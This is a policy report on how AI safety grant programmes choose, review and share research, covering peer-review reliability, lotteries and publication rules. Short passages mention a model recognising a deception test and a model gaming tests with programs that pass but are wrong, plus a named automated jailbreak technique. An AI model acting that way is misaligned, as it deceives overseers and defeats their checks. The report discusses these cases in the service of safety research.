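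One precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

Research can be risky to share even when its purpose is safety. In evaluations, for example, testers who want to know the worst a model can do look for ways to bring out its full ability. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A rival who learned such a technique in a joint safety test could use it to make a better product.

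The four areas are too broad to use as rules for a grant programme. Verification includes mathematical proofs about software, which ARIA also funds. Sharing a small program that checks proofs carries little risk, but an AI system that writes them might be very risky to share, and ARIA planned strict security for the organisation it wanted to build one. A funder would have to assess what each project will share, such as code, data or access to a model, instead of relying on the name of the field.

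Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of each area and leave the benefits for later work, so their case for cooperation is incomplete, since a safe project can still waste money. But they do show that a blanket ban excludes some work with little security value to protect. American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors in the field, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

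### Joint work by the national institutes

The government institutes founded after the Bletchley summit have worked together mostly on evaluations, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rival countries to cooperate on. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release and published a joint report in December 2024. The wider international network ran a pilot testing exercise using two existing software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

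Allies can run joint testing exercises because they already share sensitive information. If two institutes use the same software and procedures, one can build on the other's results instead of repeating the test, a practical benefit that citations would not measure. A record of the failures that one institute found and the other missed would show the value of the joint work.

Thirty countries, including China and the United States, contributed to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, published in interim form in May 2024. The report reviewed existing research and involved no new experiments, so no country had to reveal secrets or give a rival access to its models. It could give governments a common account of the risks.

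None of this is much of a guide to a £200,000 grant, because the institutes are permanent bodies with their own staff, and developers give them access to models that few university teams can get. Researchers on a grant could still benefit from the institutes' work if the grant paid them to use the same testing software. A team in Alberta and a team in Leeds could then compare results without setting up a formal partnership.

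### Teams with a company partner

Companies choose academic partners who already have promising ideas, so a funder would learn very little from comparing the average joint project with the average university project. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis, 2019) addresses this by studying scientific twins, cases where separate teams made the same discovery at about the same time. When only one team had a company partner, both still started with an equally good idea, so differences in what they did next are more likely to come from the partnership.

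Ksiazkiewicz reports a study by Bikard and colleagues, which found that academics with company partners could publish more and patent less than those without. The usual worry is that a company will insist on patents or secrecy and leave academics with less to publish. Bikard and colleagues explain their result as a division of labour, in which the company can concentrate on the commercial side and the academics on the science.

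Scientists with company partners might already have been better or busier researchers. To check, Bikard and colleagues compared 447 other papers by scientists with and without such partners. In the appendix to *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, papers by those with company partners have about 3% more citations, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The check gives no sign that one group was stronger, but its margin of error, from about 24% fewer citations to 40% more, is too wide to rule out a sizeable difference.

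Bikard and colleagues expect the benefit in research with both scientific and commercial potential, which some AI safety research has. For example, if a bank's chatbot invents account balances, the bank could fix the chatbot while a computer scientist publishes the explanation. This division of labour is less likely to work when the main finding might be that the product is unsafe.

AI companies also protect their work differently, because they can keep their training methods and the internal settings of their models secret indefinitely, whereas a patent application eventually makes an invention public. An academic partner might therefore publish many papers that leave out details other researchers need to check the work. Counting publications, as the twin study did, would not reveal this.

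AI research nonetheless depends heavily on companies. Some safety experiments on the most advanced models need more computing power than a small grant can buy, so a company's spare capacity may be worth more to a university team than a £200,000 grant.

For most of the systemic grants, the main thing a company could offer was access to a workplace rather than computing power. The two companies working with King's College London can presumably show the researchers how people's jobs are changing, and a hospital supplier or an energy firm could give other projects similar access. The twin study does not cover this kind of help, because access to a workplace is not a scientific discovery that a rival team could have made independently. The funder can judge it more directly by asking whether the project would be possible without the company, and can get the promise of access in writing.

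Working with a foreign company combines the difficulties of working across sectors and across countries. In *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty*, Fassio, Mattsson and colleagues examine the drug company AstraZeneca's academic partnerships around the world. They argue that such partnerships give a company access to a wider range of knowledge but are harder to coordinate, and that it matters whether the partners once belonged to the same institution. This fits the finding by Leahey and colleagues that mixing distant fields has fewer drawbacks among people who have worked together before. A team that has only twelve months and wants a company partner abroad would do best to choose one where it already knows somebody.

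## Can reviewers tell which projects will reduce risk?

The programmes described so far ask reviewers to judge qualities that should accompany risk reduction, but none asks them to estimate how much a project would reduce risk. For the systemic grants, the AI Safety Institute wanted projects that were "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The Alignment Project's five criteria were similar, and CIFAR gave the most weight to potential societal impact.

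Reviewers can judge a project's feasibility largely from the proposal. Its effect on risk also depends on who will use the result and what would have gone wrong without it, and few proposals include much information about either. NSF acknowledges in its general principles that it is unlikely to be meaningful to assess a small project's social benefits in isolation, and suggests assessing many projects together.

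### NSF's test of what counts as safety

NSF came closest to asking about risk when it ruled out work that made a system safer mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance. For example, a more accurate pedestrian detector makes a self-driving car safer, but an applicant would also have had to address conditions new to the system, such as fog. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a separate safety plan.

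The rule makes sense because companies improve ordinary performance anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many AI safety tests measure little besides ordinary performance. For each of dozens of language models, they combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into one score for general ability. They then calculated how closely that score matched the models' ranking on each safety test. The table gives some results for chat models, where a higher score on a safety test always means a safer model.

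| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
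| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests tracked general ability closely. On those tests, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They warn that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe work on general ability as safety work.

A test can be useful despite a high correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still show which of two training methods works better on the same model. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the applicants will hold the model constant, and not reject a proposal just because it uses TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule once a test becomes popular.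 They also point out that a low correlation does not show whether a test is good.

Their results support NSF's rule on ordinary performance but count against its decision to exclude research on attackers. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve as models became more capable, so ordinary progress would not have provided it. By that standard, the Challenge Fund was right to include attempts to bypass safeguards.

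Ren and colleagues also conclude that "alignment" tests mostly measure ability, but they mean tests of whether people prefer a model's answers. The Alignment Project funds work on a different problem, how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions. Its reviewers could still apply the same idea by asking, much as ARIA did in its cancelled competition, whether next year's models would solve a project's problem without the grant.

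### Putting a number on a project

A simple estimate of expected risk reduction multiplies four numbers:

chance the research works × chance people use it × share of the risk it removes × expected harm without it

Suppose a team wants £200,000 to develop a warning system for AI that helps run a power grid. Without the system, there is a 10% chance of a blackout costing £1 billion over the next ten years, so the expected harm is £100 million. The research has a 30% chance of working. If it works, there is a 20% chance that grid operators adopt the system, which would remove a tenth of the risk. The expected reduction in harm is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × £100 million, or £600,000, which is three times the grant.

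All these numbers and the ranges in the next table are invented. Each row of that table changes one number and leaves the others at the best guess.

| Number | Best guess | Range a reviewer might accept | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the research works | 30% | 20% to 40% | £400,000 to £800,000 |
| Chance operators use it | 20% | 5% to 40% | £150,000 to £1.2 million |
| Share of the risk it removes | 10% | 1% to 30% | £60,000 to £1.8 million |
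| Chance of the blackout without it | 10% | 0.1% to 20% | £6,000 to £1.2 million |

Researchers have spent their careers seeing which methods work, so they can probably estimate the first number to within about a factor of two. Nobody has a long record of disasters caused by advanced AI from which to estimate the last number. In this example, the answer varies by a factor of 200 depending on the chance of the blackout, the number reviewers know least about.

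A funder does not always need to know how likely a harm is. If two projects would prevent the same blackout, its probability affects both equally and cannot change which one ranks higher. Probability matters when a competition covers very different harms, such as blackouts and fake evidence in court. A funder with a broad remit could decide how much to spend on each kind of harm, then ask reviewers to compare only projects that address the same kind. That would leave the hardest judgement to people who are accountable for public money, and give reviewers questions closer to their expertise.

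The formula also shows a problem with adding up scores. It multiplies its terms, so a project with no chance of working has no value. Under CIFAR's weights, a proposal that scored zero for feasibility could still get 85% of the marks. The Alignment Project avoids this by requiring applicants to pass all five criteria, but that rule can exclude valuable projects that are unlikely to work. In the power grid example, a project with a 3% chance of removing half the risk is worth £300,000, while one with a 90% chance of removing 1% of the risk is worth £180,000. The first project is much more likely to fail a feasibility test, even though it is worth more.

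### The same proposal, different scores

Nobody has tested whether reviewers can predict which projects will reduce risk from AI. Most of the evidence on peer review comes from medicine, where studies usually measure success by publications and citations, which are easier to predict than a reduction in risk.

Even there, reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications in a replica of the review process at NIH, the American funder of medical research. They found no agreement on quality in the scores or written comments. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they converted the number of weaknesses into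 a score, but their methods differed.

The test was hard because it included no bad applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded every application in the test, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers who cannot tell excellent from good may still recognise poor work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap comes from the scoring scale, because three quarters of it meant "do not fund".

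Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't make their conclusions more dependable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded each other, and another panel would have reached different conclusions, so a panel's unanimity is weaker evidence of a good project than it seems.

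The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging, probably in part because it covers ordinary competitions with weak applications as well as strong ones. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers for each application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

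Most of the disagreement depended on which reviewer was scoring which proposal. Consistent differences in how harshly reviewers scored accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for them would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected reviewers chosen for their subject expertise to disagree less than others, but they disagreed about 15% more. Reviewers assigned to study an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members.

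This suggests that a safety funder should pay for more reviews and more reading time before it pays to train reviewers. AISI planned to complete the first stage of the Alignment Project in a week, which left little room for either. The risk is greatest when few applicants can win. *Research Funding* argues that when money is scarce, one negative review can be enough to get an application rejected, which gives a few individuals a great deal of influence over a field.

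### Do better scores lead to better research?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. It found that grants with better scores tended to produce better results, even among applicants with similar records. When a grant's score was one standard deviation worse (the typical spread between grants), its papers received about 15% fewer citations.

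Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, since NIH now rarely funds anything ranked lower. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all.

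The two results are similar, although they sound contradictory. In the full data, the average grant's papers received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A fall of 15% is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. The correlation is therefore about 0.08, and Fang and colleagues' figures imply one of about 0.09. Grants with better scores do produce more citations on average, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of everything else that determines whether a project succeeds.

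Both analyses looked only at grants that NIH had funded. Reviewers might do much better at separating these from the applications NIH rejected, but nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced with funding. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can identify seriously flawed applications. They object to the fine distinctions reviewers draw among the best applications, and a competition that funds 7.5% of its applicants has to draw such distinctions.

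Academic reviewers are likely to be good at predicting citations, since they know what their colleagues find interesting, but they have less reason to know what a grid operator will install.

### Experts are harsher, and very new ideas do worse

Reviewers disagree partly because they differ in how much they know. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school as an experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals and assigned the proposals at random, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

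In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so their distance from the subject must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of the problems. If each proposal's closest experts had decided alone, its rank would have changed by an average of about 32 places out of 150.

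This could easily make a competition that mixes disciplines unfair. If most of the reviewers are computer scientists, they will know the weaknesses of a computer scientist's methods but read a lawyer's proposal more generously. A panel made up mostly of lawyers may do the reverse. A funder can reduce the problem by giving every proposal the same mix of reviewers who work close to its field and far from it, or by comparing each score only with scores from reviewers whose fields are similarly close to the proposals they scored.

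Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals lost marks. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier research. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

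This second finding is less secure than the first. Experimenters can't make a proposal more novel without changing other things about it, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for differences such as the applicants' records and the topic. They could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. But if reviewers do undervalue them, that would help explain why interdisciplinary proposals succeed less often in Australia. It would also be a serious problem for the Alignment Project, which wanted ideas from newcomers.

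Averaging reviewers' scores, the usual way of combining them, adds to the difficulty. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings, so they lose when an agency ranks proposals by average score. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 10, 9 and 2, and all give another 7.5. The second ranks higher, with an average of 7.5 against 7, although two of the three reviewers thought the first was outstanding.

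A funder could reserve a few places for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supports, provided the objection is that the idea will probably fail. If the objection is that the research could help attackers, a single low score may matter more than any other.

### What selection can gain

Reviewers with weak judgement can still improve a portfolio of grants. The size of the improvement depends on how strongly their scores correlate with the projects' true value and on how selective the funder is.

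The table assumes 800 applications and 60 grants, roughly the size of the Alignment Project, so the top 7.5% are funded. If scores follow a normal distribution, the funded applications score an average of 1.89 standard deviations above the mean. If true values are also normally distributed, multiplying 1.89 by the correlation between scores and true values gives the funded projects' average true value, in standard deviations above the average application. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.57. The last column shows how many of the 60 projects with the highest true value would win grants.

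| Correlation between score and true value | Average value of the funded projects | Best 60 projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the same as a lottery | 0 | 4 or 5 |
| 0.09, as among the top NIH grants | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 17 |
| 1, perfect judgement | 1.89 | 60 |

At a correlation of 0.3, reviewers select more than twice as many excellent projects as a lottery would, but they still reject 49 of the best 60. The true correlation for AI safety is unknown. It could be higher than the 0.09 found at NIH, because those applications were all strong, or lower, because risk reduction is harder to predict than citations.

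Selection may still be worth its cost. If the standard deviation in value between projects is £1 million, a gain of 0.57 standard deviations on each of 60 grants comes to about £34 million, far more than the reviewers' time would cost. Careful review achieves little if most projects are worth about the same, but in AI safety a few projects probably account for most of the value, which makes good selection more valuable and missing one of those projects a bigger loss.

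A funder can use the same calculation to decide what to improve. If it attracted 1,600 applications instead of 800 and still made 60 awards, the average value of the funded projects would rise from 0.57 to about 0.65, assuming the extra applicants were as good as the first 800. Having six reviewers instead of three read each of the original 800 applications would help about as much. If a single review has a reliability of 0.23, as Hesselberg and colleagues found at Norway's research council, the extra reviewers would raise the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.35 and the average value to about 0.66. Both options double the reviewers' work, but the first also requires another 800 teams to write proposals. A funder that already has a large pool of applicants would therefore do better to add reviewers than to advertise more widely.

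### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but cannot rank the good ones, a funder can use partial randomisation. Reviewers reject proposals that fall below a standard, and the funder draws lots among the rest. In another version, the funder accepts the clear winners and draws lots only among the proposals in the middle. The AI Safety Institute reserved the option of using partial randomisation for the systemic grants, but only at the first stage, so the expert panel would still have compared the finalists.

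Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency choose among these at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The best-documented British trial is at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Its Fellows check which applications for Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, meet the academy's standard, and a lottery then decides which of those get funded. The academy wanted a simpler and more transparent process that took less of its assessors' time.

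The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs of a wider mix of ethnic backgrounds and institutions among grant winners. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) described interim results from four rounds, in which many more people from ethnic minorities had applied and won grants. The academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily. By the end of January 2025, award-holders came from 112 institutions, and more than 40 were independent researchers.

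The British Academy extended the trial and, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026), still uses partial randomisation. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%.

These results cover who applies and who wins, but not the quality of the research. The academy introduced the lottery for everyone at once, so other changes in the same years could explain some of the rise in applications. A mistake over a £10,000 grant for a historian's travel also matters less than one over a £450,000 grant for work on dangerous models.

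A limited lottery would probably lower the average value of the projects a safety funder supports only slightly. Suppose AISI gave 30 of its 60 grants to the highest-scoring applications and drew lots for the other 30 among the next 90. At a correlation of 0.3, the average value of the funded projects would fall from 0.57 to 0.53. Reviewers would not have to decide whether the sixtieth proposal was better than the sixty-first, and an unusual idea that only some of them liked would have a fair chance.

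A safety funder would need a stricter standard for entering its lottery than the British Academy uses, because safety research can do harm as well as waste money. Reviewers should therefore check proposals for possible harm as well as poor quality before the lottery, and a person rather than the lottery should decide on any that worry them.

A lottery would also help to show whether the funded work would have happened anyway, which an ordinary competition cannot do. Applicants who lose an ordinary competition are a poor comparison group because their proposals may have been worse than the winners'. Those who lose a draw differ from the winners only by luck. In the example, AISI could contact the 60 unlucky teams two years later and ask whether they had done the research with other money. If all of them replied, AISI would know, to within about 13 percentage points, what share of the research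 it funded would have gone ahead without the grants.

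## How results are shared, and when they are held back

A funded project's effect on risk depends partly on who sees its results. All the funders ask grantees to report to them, but they differ on what grantees must share with everyone else.

| Programme | What the funder receives | What grantees owe the public |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Quarterly reports, and work in progress at meetings | Every reasonable effort to spread what they learn, and open-source software |
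| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF | Annual and final reports | A short account of the outcomes, which NSF posts online |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, CIFAR | Reports after a year and at the end, and two presentations | No duty in the call |
| Challenge Fund | Progress updates and regular meetings | No duty on AISI's grants page |
| Alignment Project, grants paid by the British government | Monthly reports and a final report | No general duty to publish |
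| Safeguarded AI, the cancelled £18 million grant | Quarterly reports | Terms for the applicant to propose |

The systemic grants have the strongest duty to publish, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) allowed exceptions only by written agreement with UKRI. A team that found a weakness in a telecom network could ask for an exception, but AISI did not explain when UKRI would agree to one.

Papers that must acknowledge UKRI funding must also follow UKRI's open access policy. The policy probably covers these grants because UKRI administered them. This can be awkward for mixed teams, because a lead author in Australia whom UKRI does not fund may prefer a journal whose terms break the policy. The British co-author should then either ask the publisher to accept UKRI's licensing statement, and deposit the accepted manuscript in a repository, or find another journal.

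NSF required every applicant to submit a data management plan, which reviewers could take into account. It also planned a yearly meeting where grantees and their students could compare work. If a grantee fails to file a report, NSF delays decisions on other proposals from everyone who led the project. This is a real penalty for academics who depend on NSF, but it enforces only the filing. NSF posts public summaries unedited, so a summary can sound positive even if the project was disappointing.

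CIFAR wants its sociotechnical grantees to report their main findings and impacts within 45 days of finishing. They also present to the programme's council and at its annual meeting, mostly to people already involved in the programme. A team could use its grant to spread its results by turning them into policy or tools, or to protect them as intellectual property, for example with a patent.

### A contract that allows publication without requiring it

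DSIT, the government department that houses AISI, has published its standard contract for the Alignment Project grants it funds. Other funders in the coalition may use different terms. Grantees own what they produce, and the government gets a permanent, free licence to use it in support of other projects, including by publishing or selling it. DSIT lets grantees spend the money on publishing their research but does not generally require them to publish, though each grant has its own milestones and some may include a paper. The signed contracts may differ from the published template, which still contains a civil servant's comment asking whether one clause needs changing.

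The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder. It expected venture-backed start-ups to have more commercial or sensitive information to protect, and advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. OpenAI was firmer in the guidance for its own alignment grants, saying it expected recipients to make their results public by the end of the grant.

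The AI Security Institute has not committed to publishing the final reports it receives, although applicants had to explain how they would share their findings. It could publish a summary of each project without changing the contract, because grantees have agreed to let the government use their monitoring reports to publicise their work. Members of the public can also request a report under freedom of information law, but DSIT decides which parts are exempt.

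Two clauses could make a cautious grantee hesitate to publish. One bars grantees from disclosing DSIT's confidential information, which the contract defines to include anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Grantees own what they produce themselves, but an idea may arise during a monthly call with an AISI sponsor. The two sides would then have to agree whose idea it was before the grantee could safely publish it.

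The other clause lets DSIT suspend or reclaim a grant if one of the recipient's employees brings the department into disrepute. If a grantee discovered that AISI's tests miss a dangerous ability, publishing the discovery would help everyone who relies on the tests but embarrass the department that pays for them. DSIT would find it hard to defend using the clause against honest research, but a university's lawyers might still advise the team to ask the department before publishing. DSIT could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts research findings. Grantees would still depend on the department's restraint, because either side can end the contract with 30 working days' notice.

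Payment in arrears can leave grantees with a large gap to cover. They have until the tenth working day of each month to claim the previous month's costs, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A team that spends £30,000 a month from the beginning of March, and claims at the deadline, might not be paid for March until the middle of May, when it would have spent about £75,000. Under the contract, a non-profit that needs a loan to cover this must first get DSIT's consent.

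### Why release safety research

Other researchers can check a result only if they can see how the team reached it. For example, a model that passed a test for deception may have recognised the test, which is the problem the Tübingen project is studying. Outsiders need the prompts, the scoring rules and some of the model's answers to look for signs of this, which they could not do from a one-page summary for the funder.

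Openness also saves work. Journals prefer successes, so a team that spends a year on a method that fails may never write a paper about it. The final report it has to send its funder may be the only record of the failure. With sixty alignment projects on related questions, another team could easily spend public money on the same mistake, which is a good reason to publish the final reports as well as the papers.

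Research on systemic safety often has to be published to be useful. A study of how local government staff rely on AI reduces risk only if councils hear about it, and it contains little that an attacker could use.

### Why hold some of it back

AISI has published some research on defeating safeguards. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended AI systems. Developers who know about the technique can try to block it, but criminals can also use that knowledge to try to attack systems that don't yet block it.

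In software security, the person who finds a flaw customarily reports it privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the details are published afterwards. In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach suits AI safeguards. It suits a model that runs on a company's own servers, since the company can change the safeguards for everyone at once. It works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

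AISI's research on biological AI shows how hard it can be to decide whether to publish a result. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for openly available protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training by a user. Governments need to know this before they rely on the safeguard, but publishing it also lets someone who wants to misuse a protein model learn that further training is worth trying.

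A common compromise is to publish the findings and restrict access to the tool. AISI has published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If agents can do this reliably, keeping the code private protects much less than it used to, and researchers may have to leave steps out of the paper too. But leaving out steps also stops honest researchers from checking the work, so the compromise has greater drawbacks as agents improve.

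Safety research can also make AI more capable without directly helping an attacker. A better way to train an honest model may produce a better product, and the developer may use that advantage to speed up development. This is a weaker reason for secrecy than a working attack, because the harm is indirect and developers cannot use a safety method they never see. The concern matters most when a project's main result is a more powerful system, as with the organisation ARIA wanted to create.

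### ARIA's two policies

ARIA planned a secure environment for its machine learning organisation to prevent leaks of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and of specific ideas for algorithms. It set no fixed terms on intellectual property, but applicants had to explain when they would patent an invention, keep it as a trade secret or release it in the public interest. They also had to keep inventions from passing to a spin-off or licensee with a different mission. ARIA later cancelled the competition for the organisation.

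This arrangement would have left each decision to people who understood the work, under a board with a duty to humanity as a whole. Outsiders would have had little information with which to judge those decisions, because a board can't fully explain why it is keeping an algorithm secret without describing the algorithm. ARIA expected the organisation to share safety-critical information with bodies such as AISI, which could have provided some outside scrutiny.

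ARIA has chosen the opposite policy for the programme's mathematical toolkit, which it promises to release as open source, partly so that leading AI companies can use it to train their models. Dalrymple argues that a model rewarded for passing ordinary tests may learn to cheat by writing programs that pass every test the developers thought of but are still wrong. A proof has to cover every case, so a small program that checks proofs gives the model a training signal that is much harder to cheat.

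Dalrymple calls this "a win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more useful. The objection is that ARIA would be helping companies build more capable models, and skill at reasoning about software can also help a model find flaws to attack. Dalrymple expects models to gain much of this ability soon anyway. If so, the release adds little danger but also helps the companies less than ARIA hopes. Developers of secure software would then gain most, and they need the toolkit to be open so that they can inspect the checker they rely on.

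The two policies are consistent if ARIA judges each output by what people could do with it. A proof checker is useful mainly to people who want correct software, whereas the weights of a powerful model are useful for almost anything. AISI could make the same distinction in its contracts by asking each team, before the work starts, which outputs it will release, which it will show only to developers, and who will decide what to do if the results are more dangerous than expected.

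### Do researchers obey sharing rules?

Researchers often promise to share data and then do not. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that included an offer to share it. Only 14% of the requests received a reply, and 6.8% yielded the data. Some researchers who did not share may have changed jobs or needed to protect patients' privacy, but they had published the offer only a short time before.

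Researchers are more likely to make their papers free to read, as funders require, when the funder can check and penalize those who don't. *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) covers more than a million papers whose funders required free access. About two thirds were free to read. The figure was around 90% for NIH and for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, both of which can withhold money from researchers who do not comply. It was 23% for Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities. Medicine also has a large public archive and a longer habit of using it, so enforcement explains only part of the gap.

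The Canadian figure should concern CIFAR, because its sociotechnical grantees come from the same disciplines and its call does not require them to publish. AISI's requirement to make "every reasonable effort" is also hard to enforce, because a grantee could claim to have met it by giving one talk. The duty to release software is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether the code is online.

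Free access seems to help people outside universities. In 2008, the NIH began requiring free access to the research it funded. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, found that patents then cited that research 12% to 27% more often, while citations by other academics did not change. Most academics already had access through their libraries, but many inventors did not. This result is more relevant to a safety funder than a rise in academic citations would be, because the funder wants engineers and officials to use its research.

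AISI pays in arrears, so it could enforce a duty to share by withholding the last monthly payment until the grantee had put its paper, code and data in a public archive, or AISI had agreed that some of them could be held back. On a six-month grant of £200,000 paid in equal instalments, that payment would be about £33,000, which is enough for a university's finance office to notice. AISI would have to accept a draft paper to be fair to small teams, because a journal can take more than six months to publish one.

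### What the first grants have produced

Many of the grants are too recent to judge how well their results are shared. Augusta University's NSF grant was due to end on 30 November 2026, so its final report and public summary are not due until 30 March 2027. The Alignment Project announced its awards in February 2026, so only its shortest projects could have finished by autumn 2026.

The systemic projects should have more results to share. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, its April 2025 announcement of the awards, AISI said it expected "crucial insights" within 12 months. At least two of the international teams and one of NSF's first projects have released papers.

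- The leads of the Southampton, University College London and Queensland project are among the authors of *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025). They tested how well 25 models could work out where a photograph was taken. The models did badly on ordinary street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media.
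- The Oxford, McGill and Mila leads are among the authors of *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), which maps the links between websites to help researchers estimate how reliable each site is. The map covers one month, with 45 million sites and pages and a billion links, and the team released its code and data.
- At the University of Virginia, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) wrote *CRASH*, on the same problem as the university's NSF project. They trained simulated cars to cause collisions with self-driving software, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Retraining the software on its failures cut its collision rate by 26%. The road was a simplified two-lane highway.

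The geolocation paper is a good test of the argument about openness, and publishing it probably helps defenders more than stalkers. A stalker could learn from the paper that the models work on holiday snaps, but could also find that out in a minute by uploading one. A regulator or a developer would find it much harder to compare 25 models themselves. The balance would be different if the team had found a way to make the models more accurate.

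All three papers describe useful early steps, and none reports that a government or company has adopted the work. The website map is the closest to a tool that others can use. The driving research would need tests on realistic roads before a manufacturer had much reason to use it. The papers can be linked to the grants by author names and subjects, but those links don't show how much of the research the grants paid for, because teams often begin work before an award and professors usually have several sources of money.

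AISI makes it hard to follow what became of its grants. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 included the announcements of both the systemic and the alignment awards, but none of the titles or summaries presented results from either group. AISI could publicise its grantees' results, as it has done for other research it paid for, including a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI based on interviews about whether AI could automate AI research.

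### Judging the programmes themselves

None of the six programmes appears to have published an evaluation of what its grants achieved. ARIA has been the most open about changing its mind, but Dalrymple's explanation was about the pace of AI progress and did not assess the teams' work.

At least two of the funders defined success in advance. NSF said it would consider its programme successful if developers of future systems could explain in plain terms why a system was safe to deploy, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard is ambitious and hard to test. Even if developers met it, NSF would have to find out whether they had learned how from its grantees or from someone else.

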